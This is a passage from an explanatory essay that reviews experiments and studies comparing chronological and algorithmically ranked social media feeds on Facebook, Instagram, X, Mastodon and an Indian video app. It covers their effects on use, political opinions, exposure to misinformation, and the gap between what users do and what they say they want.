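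Mosseri describes a similar spiral in the opposite direction. Social Media Today quoted him in 2024 on Instagram's repeated tests of a feed with only followed accounts. He said some people were happy with it, and many forgot they were using it. On average, though, people in the tests used the app less and less and reported being less satisfied. They also sent their friends fewer likes, comments and messages, and those friends then began using Instagram less too. He gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how large these effects were.

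### Extending the follow graph without learned ranking

Readers can fix some of the weaknesses of following with tools that don't rely on data about their behaviour. A list is the most direct remedy for crowding. The reader in the example could put the 90 friends on a list and open it as a separate feed of 13 posts a day, leaving the publishers for another time. Instagram's Favorites is similar. Meta says people can add accounts to their favourites and browse them in one place. The drawback is that the reader has to sort the accounts and keep the list current.

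Companies have little commercial reason to promote such tools. Mosseri told Kafka that Threads had added hashtags and feeds based on lists because people asked for them, and that neither had affected engagement, though he didn't regret building them. Engagement is a poor test of a list, since one that lets someone catch up with friends in five minutes may well reduce the time they spend in the app.

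Reposts help readers discover people they don't follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found posts by such people even in participants' chronological Twitter feeds. Angus and Nagappa recall that most people once had a few friends who reliably found funny or important things online and passed them along. "In a sense, we were the algorithms," they write. The reader can see who passed a post on and decide whether to keep trusting that person's taste. But reposts also add to the number of posts in a feed, and several friends may share the same thing.

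Mastodon's home feed uses these tools alone. It contains posts from accounts the reader follows, posts those accounts boost, and posts with hashtags the reader follows. A reader who follows a hashtag about moss sees posts about moss from accounts they don't follow. *Taking Control of Your Timeline* notes that readers can also follow blogs, podcasts and video channels on compatible services, mute an account for a set period (for example, while it is live-blogging a football match), and switch off boosts from someone who boosts too much.

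Outside developers have added more features, since Mastodon lets them build their own apps for reading it. Liu and colleagues report that Tusky can mute hashtags and hide all boosts, Ivory suppresses duplicate boosts, and Elk gathers scattered replies into connected threads. Phanpy's Catch-Up feature collects the last few hours of the home feed and lets the reader sort the posts or group them by author. Six hours of the example feed would hold about 53 posts from only 13 authors, three of them friends. Grouping the posts by author makes the friends easy to spot without hiding any publisher's posts.

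Bonfire, a platform with a similar design, offers the most options. Its readers can sort a feed by date, replies, boosts or likes, and filter it by type of post. Some of these choices bring back old problems. Sorting by likes requires no profile of the reader, but it favours accounts with large audiences, so a friend's photo with six likes would sink below almost anything from a national newspaper. Sorting by replies may favour provocations for the same reason that giving replies a heavy weight does on X. But on Bonfire the reader picked the rule, knows what it is and can change it back.

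All these tools work on posts that have already reached the reader through a followed account or hashtag. They can't find a stranger's post that the reader would love if it lacks a followed hashtag and no followed account has shared it. *Taking Control of Your Timeline* describes Bluesky as much better at finding such posts, because its custom feeds can draw on public posts from the whole network, but says it gives readers fewer ways to arrange what they get. According to the essay, there seems to be no technical reason why one service couldn't offer both.

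## What happens when people are moved from one kind of feed to another

Mosseri's account of Instagram's tests is hard to assess because Instagram hasn't published the results. A few academic teams have published similar experiments. They randomly assign people to different feeds, wait some weeks and compare the groups. People who choose a chronological feed differ in many ways from people who don't. Random assignment spreads those differences evenly across the groups, so a large gap between them at the end probably comes from the feed.

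### Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta worked with academics on several experiments around the US presidential election. Guess and colleagues reported the one on chronological feeds in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, which *Science* published in July 2023. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the design. In August 2020 an invitation appeared at the top of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds. American adults who accepted received five surveys and shared their activity on the apps. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

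People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps, and liked, commented and reshared less. Some of them spent more time on other platforms. Iyer reports increases over the whole study of 2.19 hours on TikTok (36 percent) and 5.63 hours on YouTube (20 percent), or about 10 and 26 minutes a week.

The changes in the Facebook feed did not fully support either side of the argument about ranking. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, but the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from the opposite side fell from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports increases in posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. The feed also became more political. On Instagram,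 the changes in untrustworthy and uncivil posts were not statistically significant.

None of this had a detectable effect on people's politics. After three months, the two groups were similarly polarised, both in their views on issues and in their feelings about the other party (affective polarisation). They also had similar knowledge of the election and were about equally likely to vote. Iyer cautions that three months may be too short, that the United States may be unusual, and that participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends passed on.

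In a companion experiment, researchers kept Facebook's ranking but removed everything that friends, groups and pages had reshared. Posts from untrustworthy news sources fell by more than half. This suggests that reshares account for much of the untrustworthy material, and that a chronological feed without them might look rather different from the one Guess and colleagues tested. People used Facebook only about 5 percent less, according to Iyer's figures for the two groups, and their polarisation didn't change. They also knew somewhat less about the news, although this result disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble Facebook's users as a whole.

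### Meta's emergency changes during the experiment

A serious complication in the comparison with ranked feeds is that the control group saw less unreliable news than usual for part of the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the experiment to make such news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

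Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data and found that the share of Facebook news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent from 3 November 2020 and stayed low until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

Together, the two figures suggest that the criticism shrinks the finding a good deal but doesn't obviously reverse it. If the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, an equally long ranked feed contained 59. Undoing a 24 percent drop raises the 59 to about 78, so the chronological feed would have 29 percent more untrustworthy content than the ranked one, not 69 percent more. The real correction is probably smaller, because the emergency changes covered only about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The estimate is also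 rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues don't think this is enough, because the system changed partway through the study and readers had no way of knowing. They add that some of the other results might not replicate under ordinary ranking. The finding about attitudes could be one of these, since a three-month comparison with an unusually clean feed is a poor test of whether the normal one does harm. They also conclude that if Meta could cut the share of untrustworthy news by a quarter within weeks, ranking can be a useful tool against misinformation when a company wants to use it that way. Some Facebook employees say the company later dropped the measures for the sake of growth.

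Michael Wagner, the University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whose job was to evaluate the researchers' collaboration with Meta, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that made the researchers less independent.

### X in the summer of 2023

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by running their experiment without X's help. They only had to pay people to stay on either the "For you" tab or the chronological "Following" tab.

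The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and the researchers assigned each to one of the two feeds with equal probability. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 completed a second survey, and about 85 percent of these reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time. Some participants installed a browser extension that let the researchers check, and 89 percent of them were on their assigned feed.

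Before the study, 76 percent of participants used "For you" and 24 percent used "Following". Random assignment thus produced two experiments, one that switched ranking on for some people who had been reading chronologically and one that switched it off for some people who were used to it. The table gives the results for all four groups, in percent except where noted.

| At the end of the study | Began on "Following", stayed | Began on "Following", switched to "For you" | Began on "For you", stayed | Began on "For you", switched to "Following" |
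|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime (average score out of 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

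Switching ranking on made people use X more and moved their opinions to the right. The differences between the first two columns are statistically significant in every row. About one person in 18 answered differently about Trump because of the assigned feed. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much people's views already differ. The intervention was also small, since people only used a different tab for seven weeks.

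The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views were largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. Feelings about the two parties and people's own party allegiance didn't change in any group. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities take longer to shift than opinions on current issues. They can still change somewhat over short periods, since Piccardi and colleagues (2025) altered affective polarisation by moving hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds.

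To find out what the ranking favoured, the researchers used the browser extension to record the first 100 posts each participant would see on each tab. The median post had 40 likes on "Following" and 933 on "For you". Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 percent of the feed on "Following" to 11.3 percent on "For you", while posts from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4 to 51.6 percent and those from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent. The share of liberal posts barely changed, and they were about twice as common as conservative ones on both tabs, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

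The loss of news was much larger than the conservative tilt, which attracted most of the attention. A reader who moved to "For you" saw less than half as many posts from news organisations and considerably more from activists. Either change could affect opinions, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Why switching ranking off did not undo the effect

The last two columns of the table are almost the same. Seven weeks without ranking made no significant difference to the opinions of people who were used to the "For you" feed. A small sample can't explain this, because this part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

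Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. Suppose a reader switches from "Following" to "For you", sees an activist's post, likes it and follows the activist. If the reader then switches back to "Following", the ranking stops, but the activist's posts still appear because the reader still follows an account that the ranking helped them find.

The data fit this explanation well. People who switched to "For you" became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. Afterward, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their "Following" tabs was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher than for people who had stayed on "Following" throughout. There was no such difference before the experiment.

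In the table, the three groups that had used "For you" have similar opinions, while the group that stayed on "Following" differs from them. This is roughly what one would expect if using "For you" for a period has a lasting effect.

The weak point is that the researchers never switched ranking on and then off again for the same people. The claim that opinions don't shift back rests on people who had chosen "For you", or left it as it was, long before the study. People who had sought out the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for those differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that something they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, could still make the two groups respond differently.

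In the Meta experiment, Guess and colleagues tested only the removal of ranking, on people who had used ranked feeds for years. If the explanation is right, ranking could already have influenced these people's politics through the friends, groups and pages they had added, and switching it off could still have had no effect. A following feed would also depend on the platform more than it appears to, because a reader may have found many of its accounts through the recommendations that the feed is supposed to replace.

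Studies in which people leave a platform offer a partial check, because leaving also removes posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In a larger study, people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

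### How much less people use an unranked feed

Mosseri warned that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply, The Next Web reported. He didn't say which test the 50 percent figure came from, how many people took part, how long it lasted or which reactions it counted. "As much as" also suggests that the figure is the top of a range.

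Published figures from other tests are lower. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper about personalised feeds, collects several. In 2020 Meta tried semi-chronological feeds, which cut time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed for a long period, and by November 2021 they were seeing about 38 percent fewer posts a day than other users.

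The largest experiment of this kind took place in India. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with a TikTok-like app of about 200 million users, called TipTop in the paper. For a month, 2 million randomly selected users saw randomly chosen posts instead of their personalised feed, while 6 million kept the normal one. The random feed was not chronological, and people on TipTop seldom follow each other, so the experiment shows what happens when personalisation is removed and no other ranking replaces it.

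| Service | What replaced the usual feed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | Semi-chronological feed | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | Semi-chronological feed | 10% less time |
| Twitter, 2021 | Chronological feed | 38% fewer posts seen per day |
| TipTop | Random posts | 35% less time, 14% fewer posts viewed |
| X, 2023 | "Following" tab | 1.6 points fewer people using X as much as before (not significant) |
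| Instagram, per Mosseri in 2026 | Chronological feed | "As much as" 50% less engagement |

Mosseri didn't define engagement, which matters because the size of a drop can depend on the measure. In the TipTop row, the same people in the same month reduced their use by 35 percent on one measure and 14 percent on another. Comments, for example, could halve while time spent fell much less.

The 50 percent figure could still be accurate. In 2020 Instagram's main feed came almost entirely from followed accounts, so a chronological version mostly changed the order. By 2024 recommendations supplied half of what people saw there, so a bigger drop in use after removing them would not be surprising. But the figure would then mainly measure the effect of losing recommended posts, and would be weak evidence on whether ranking or time order works better for posts from friends.

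A fall in engagement also doesn't show that people are worse off. The Next Web notes that Mosseri left out wellbeing, regret and how people feel after using the app, and that the Australian bill treats heavy use as the harm. His claim about satisfaction is more relevant, but a score for satisfaction with Instagram doesn't measure satisfaction with life.

Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and happiness, and found no significant effect of switching in either direction. But people on X who were moved off the ranked feed kept using the app about as much as before, so the result doesn't show how someone would feel after halving their use. Meta could run a useful test by following people on Instagram for several months and measuring their use, their satisfaction with the app and their wellbeing together.

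### Random posts and people's tastes

Kalra mainly wanted to know how the experiment affected people's exposure to hateful posts. The study counted political posts as toxic if Google's Perspective tool rated them as abusive, and many of these attacked India's Muslim minority. People shown random posts saw 27 percent fewer toxic posts on average, and those who had seen the most saw about half as many. People who had seen the fewest saw slightly more, up from 10 a month to 13, because the personalised feed had shown them fewer than a random selection would.

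The number of toxic posts people shared fell by only 20 percent. When people came across one, they were 18 percent more likely to share it than before, and those who liked such posts most went looking for them. The same people cut their use of TipTop most and reported spending more time on other apps. Political attitudes did not differ between the groups in a survey afterwards, which was precise enough to detect a shift of five percentage points.

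Kalra concludes that people's tastes are fairly stable and that personalisation mostly serves them. This appears to conflict with the X experiment, where seven weeks of ranking changed both opinions and habits. Two differences between the studies could partly explain the conflict. X's ranking seems to have had its lasting effect through the follow graph, and TipTop barely has one. Kalra also switched personalisation off for people who were used to it, and on X, switching ranking off for people used to it did not change their attitudes either.

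### Why results from one platform and year may not carry over

The experiments on Facebook and X changed different things. On Facebook in 2020, the ranked and chronological feeds showed posts from mostly the same friends, groups and pages, but in a different order. On X in 2023, the "For you" feed also included posts from accounts people didn't follow. The X experiment had the larger political effect, which is not very surprising given this difference.

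The platforms also differ in how much political content they carry. Posts linking to political news made up 3.9 percent of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, according to Iyer. Nearly half of the posts in the X study's chronological feeds were political in some way. The X figure uses a much broader definition, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that there is far more political material to rank on X.

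The direction of the effect may depend on the place and time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that ranking promotes whatever is most engaging, which in this case was conservative content. Elsewhere, ranking might favour the left. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, added that a study of frequent users can't show how X would affect someone new to it. Newcomers are perhaps the most interesting case, since they don't follow any accounts yet and ranking may help them build their entire list.

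X has replaced the ranking system that Gauthier and colleagues tested, and in 2026 it was changing the weights every few weeks. Their finding that ranking can shift opinions by changing whom people follow will probably hold for longer than their finding that it shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations to the right. Measuring the new system's effect would require another experiment, and X could change the system again before the results came out.

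### Moving one person and moving everyone

All these experiments switched some people to a different feed while everyone else kept theirs. A law or a company decision could switch millions at once, and the effect on each person might then be quite different.

Likes are a simple example. Suppose that a person on a chronological feed uses an app 20 percent less and gives out 20 percent fewer likes. If only one person moves, that person's friends carry on as before, and the person receives as many likes as ever. If everyone moves, everyone also receives fewer likes, which may make the app less attractive and reduce use further. If *d* is the drop when one person moves, and each 1 percent fall in everyone's use causes a further fall of *f* percent, then

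total drop = *d* ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *d* is 20 percent and *f* is 0.3 (both invented), the total drop is about 29 percent, but an ordinary experiment would measure 20 percent. This is the spiral Mosseri described in Instagram's own tests. But *f* could also be negative. If chronological feeds made friends' posts easier to find, people might post more and draw each other back. With *f* at −0.3, the total drop would be about 15 percent.

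People who post would also adapt. When one percent of readers move, a publisher has no reason to change its habits. If all of them moved, posting 40 times a day would become a good way to be noticed, and chronological feeds would be more crowded than in any experiment. Posts written to provoke replies, however, would lose much of their advantage. Kalra treats the absence of such reactions as a strength of the TipTop study, and it is a strength for measuring how individuals respond. But it also means the study can't be used to predict what the app would be like if it dropped personalisation for all 200 million users.

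Some effects appear only across a whole network, such as whether the audiences of different newspapers overlap. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to estimate these effects with a simulation. They fitted a two-stage model to records of which politicians and news outlets Italian Twitter users retweeted between 2018 and 2022. The first stage determines which posts each user sees, based on what similar users retweet and how often each account posts. The second determines whether the user retweets them, based on the previous month's behaviour. The researchers could then change what everyone saw in the simulation without changing how inclined they were to retweet it.

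In the simulation, moving everyone to a chronological feed made people spread their retweets over more accounts and reduced the separation between groups of accounts with different audiences. Both results held in every simulated month, and engagement fell modestly. Pisani and colleagues suggest that individual experiments could have missed such changes, because a debate can become less divided into camps without anyone changing their mind.

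The model leaves out two important things. It fixes the number of posts from each politician and outlet, so nobody in it responds to the chronological feed by posting more. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before. This rules out the discovery of new accounts, which seems to have produced the lasting effect on X. In addition, the simulated debate starts out somewhat more segregated than the real one. The results are a reason to test a chronological feed on a whole community, perhaps one country or one language at a time, but they aren't yet a forecast of what such a test would find.

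Pisani and colleagues also looked for a change to the feed that would raise engagement while making the debate more varied and less segregated. They found one, but it increased variety and reduced segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

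## Does behaviour show what people want from a feed?

Platforms defend learned ranking mainly by pointing to what people do. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People use ranked feeds more than chronological ones.
2. People prefer what they use more.
3. So ranked feeds serve people better.

The experiments described above mostly support the first premise, and so do companies' longer tests. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day of discussion among academics and staff from seven large platforms. Several companies had kept some users on chronological feeds and found that these users spent less time on the platform and returned less often, and that both effects lasted for months or years. Short tests may understate these effects. In one Facebook experiment with a semi-chronological feed, time spent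 was down only 3 percent after ten days but was still falling when the experiment ended.

But these tests compare whole feeds. The companies' normal ranking also rewards signs of quality, and their chronological feeds usually keep some quality filters and limits on repetition. The extra use is therefore evidence in favour of the ranked feed as a whole, and only partly in favour of predicting engagement.

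The conclusion also goes further than the premises. People who use a ranked feed more than a chronological one might still prefer a feed that nobody has offered them, such as the same ranking with different weights. An average can also hide a large minority who would be better off with a chronological feed. But most of the dispute is about whether use shows preference. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

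### The snack bowl, the quarrel and the cancelled train

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, even while reaching for another chip. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill, yet the host would have seen the same emptying bowl.

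An argument is harder to judge. Suppose a reader spends 20 minutes arguing with a stranger about cycle lanes and goes to bed annoyed. The software records a long visit and several replies, and will probably treat both as reasons to show similar posts. It has no record of the reader's regret unless the reader mutes the stranger or marks the post as unwanted. Cunningham and colleagues report that reactions that take effort, such as longer comments, tend to be more strongly associated with people returning to a platform than quick reactions are. Giving effort more weight is sensible in general, but angry people write long comments too. The reader might also decide a week later that the argument was worth having.

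Behaviour can also understate what a post is worth. If a neighbour posts that the 8:15 train is cancelled, a reader might read it in ten seconds, close the app and catch an earlier train. It may be the most useful post they see that week, but it got no like and little viewing time, and it ended the visit. Instagram predicts whether the first post will keep a reader in the feed, and the neighbour's post would do badly on that measure.

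These cases show that people's behaviour doesn't always reflect what they want from a feed, but they can't show how often the two differ. Most people who watch football clips for an hour, for example, presumably like football.

### A model with an impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues build a mathematical model of the snack bowl example. They assume that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so nothing in the model depends on advertising or profit. The problem arises because the platform infers what people want from how long they stay. An independent browser plug-in that reordered posts according to someone's past activity would have the same problem.

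Each reader in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the reader goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Average value of a post to the reflective self, while it is still interested | 1.5 |
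| W | Value of what the reader could do elsewhere in the time one post takes | 1 |
| q | Chance, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested | 0.9 |
| p | Chance that a post makes the impulsive self carry on, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness" | Varies |

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested, which lasts for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) posts, and the reader gains v − W from each. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the reader can leave only when a post fails to grip the impulsive self. This takes another p ÷ (1 − p) posts on average. The reader gets nothing from them and loses W each time. Adding the phases together gives

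average posts per visit = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

In the example, the reflective self wants ten posts, worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 in total. Moreishness makes the visit longer and less valuable.

| Moreishness (p) | Average posts per visit | Value of a visit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 15 | 0 |
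| Higher | None, because the reader stops visiting | 0 |

When moreishness goes from 0 to 0.8, visits get 40 percent longer and lose 80 percent of their value. A platform that tracked only the length of visits would count this as a success and keep increasing moreishness. Visits would grow to 15 posts, and then the reader would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare quitting this way to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

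A platform can also lengthen visits by finding posts that hold the reflective self's interest. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93, the average visit again lasts 14 posts but is now worth 7. The platform therefore cannot use visit length alone to distinguish this feed from one whose visits are worth a seventh as much.

A gripping post may also be a better one, so moreishness isn't always bad for the reader. Suppose v rises by 0.4 × p. A visit is then worth 6 at p = 0.5, compared with 5 when there is no moreishness. The value falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and to zero just below p = 0.9, where visits last almost 19 posts. Some pursuit of engagement therefore helps this reader, but maximising it removes the whole benefit.

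The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos needs no justification can reject that. The model also assumes that people can roughly predict what they will get out of a visit and will stay away if they expect to be worse off. Most importantly, nobody knows p for any real feed. The model proves that longer use can accompany lower value, but finding out whether a particular feed works this way takes other evidence.

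### Whether people come back

Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, how often people return should be a better guide to value than how long they stay. The companies' experience supports this to some extent. Facebook applied fewer of its quality measures, such as those against clickbait, when ranking posts for one group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

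In both cases, what people did in the first month was a poor guide to what they did later. Cunningham and colleagues say that platforms' tests typically last one or two weeks. A platform that judges changes by such short tests could easily make the wrong choice.

Long-term use is also the best behavioural evidence for ranked feeds, because people whose feeds were kept chronological for years still used the services less. A difference that lasts for years is much harder to dismiss as a passing impulse than a long evening of scrolling. But use is an imprecise measure of how much people value a feed. The reader in the example keeps coming back whether a visit is worth 5 or 1. Real people also open apps out of habit, or because their friends are there, and may keep doing so even if they wish the feed were different.

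Companies don't rely on engagement alone either. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise political posts in the feed. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and training models to predict the answers. These answers are much harder to predict than clicks. One company reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means its model accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation.

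### Why stated wishes can mislead too

Someone may ask for long articles about climate policy and then scroll past every one. Other content in the feed may have distracted them, or the request may have described the person they would like to be. In the second case, a feed that followed the request exactly might be worthwhile but dull.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from less reliable sources in a mock feed. In interviews, they blamed algorithms that put engagement before quality. They may be right, but they may also have said they wanted accurate news because it is the respectable answer to give a researcher.

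To reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a feed for an invented person. These feeds were higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and participants considered them more satisfying. They also included entertainment and the person's own interests, not just worthy material. Still, it is easier to choose restraint for someone else, and no participant had to use the feeds. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 people and deliberately left out those who showed no gap between words and behaviour. The study helps show how people explain the gap to themselves, but it can't establish how common the gap is.

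People may also lack the information to answer well. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), a study of six countries, cites earlier research in which fewer than half of users in Germany, Britain and the United States knew that algorithms curate their feeds. Someone who has never used a chronological feed may expect friends' photos and get headlines from the publishers they follow. Someone on a ranked feed can't easily tell which of their friends' posts they haven't been shown. Mosseri claims that people became less satisfied in Instagram's tests. If Instagram published the figures, that drop in satisfaction would matter more than the fall in use, because those people had tried the feed they were rating.

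How people are asked also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 percent of participants preferred a feed based on an interview about what they wanted, while 29 percent preferred a baseline feed. When participants filled in a structured form instead, the two feeds were nearly tied. Quick feedback on posts doesn't solve the problem, since it leaves out people's reasons. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan report that seven participants saw the software infer the wrong reason for their reaction to a post.

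None of this makes behaviour a better guide than stated aspirations, which are also part of what people want. If a guest eats the chips and asks the host to remove them, both the eating and the request tell the host something about what the guest wants. A platform can be fairly confident when behaviour and stated aspirations agree, but when they conflict, someone has to decide which should count, and at present the platform usually does.

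### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, asked people about real posts from their own feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's feed, as ranked by Twitter, while covering the screen so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed.

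Participants then saw all these posts mixed together in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, what emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel. If they considered a post political, they also judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards political opponents and how it affected their view of each side. The table shows how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones.

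| Measure | Ranked compared with chronological (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Reader wants to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
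| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |

Overall, people wanted the ranked posts very slightly more. Twitter's own test had found a much bigger difference in behaviour, the 38 percent drop in posts seen per day. The two figures are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. But if the main reason people used the ranked feed more was that it was better at finding posts they wanted, their ratings should have favoured it more clearly.

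For political posts, however, readers rated the ones Twitter's ranking picked lower than the ones in the chronological feed (−0.18). Both sets were political, so a general dislike of politics can't explain the difference. The ranking picked angrier and more partisan posts, presumably because it predicted that people would react to them, and readers wanted those less. This is direct evidence of a gap between what the software predicted people would engage with and what they said they wanted.

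Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a company would favour whatever brings users back in a good mood. Instead, people felt more of all four emotions. The effect was mixed, and some people may think the extra happiness is worth the extra anger, sadness and anxiety.

### When people ask to hear less from the other side

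Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, scored each post 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to do well on stated preference because it was built from those answers, so its other effects are more interesting.

The simulated feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped posts from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because fewer posts attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' views of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

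A feed that gives people what they ask for may be calmer but also more one-sided. Whether the one-sidedness is a problem depends on what the feed is for. Someone who opens an app to relax has no duty to read opposing views, but one-sided feeds may be more worrying in a country where most people get their news from them.

Whether people ask for more from their own group seems to depend on the kind of group. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced this effect. People may endorse political loyalty on reflection but be less comfortable with a habit of clicking on posts by people of their own race.

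A small change to the simulation removed much of the problem. When two posts had the same score, the researchers ranked the one less hostile to opponents higher instead of choosing at random. Hostile posts became much rarer than in either of Twitter's feeds, without an increase in posts from the reader's own side. Ties are common because there are only three possible scores, so this rule can change the feed a lot without overriding any stated wish, though readers hadn't asked for it.

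The simulation had only 20 posts to choose from for each reader, and Twitter's ranking had chosen about half of them. A reader might have welcomed a courteous post from an opponent but not had one among the 20. A live version with millions of posts could produce quite different results.

The comparison between ranked and chronological posts is more reliable because the researchers specified the tests in advance, but it has limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent against 43). They rated posts individually, which measures whether the software picks posts people endorse but doesn't capture qualities of the whole feed, such as confidence that it hasn't left out a friend's news. The chronological feed also didn't reflect only deliberate choices, because people find some of the accounts they follow through ranking.

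### What people say about feeds as a whole

YouGov has asked Americans about the whole feed. According to its *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26 percent prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 38 percent prefer chronological feeds and 44 percent prefer algorithmic ones.

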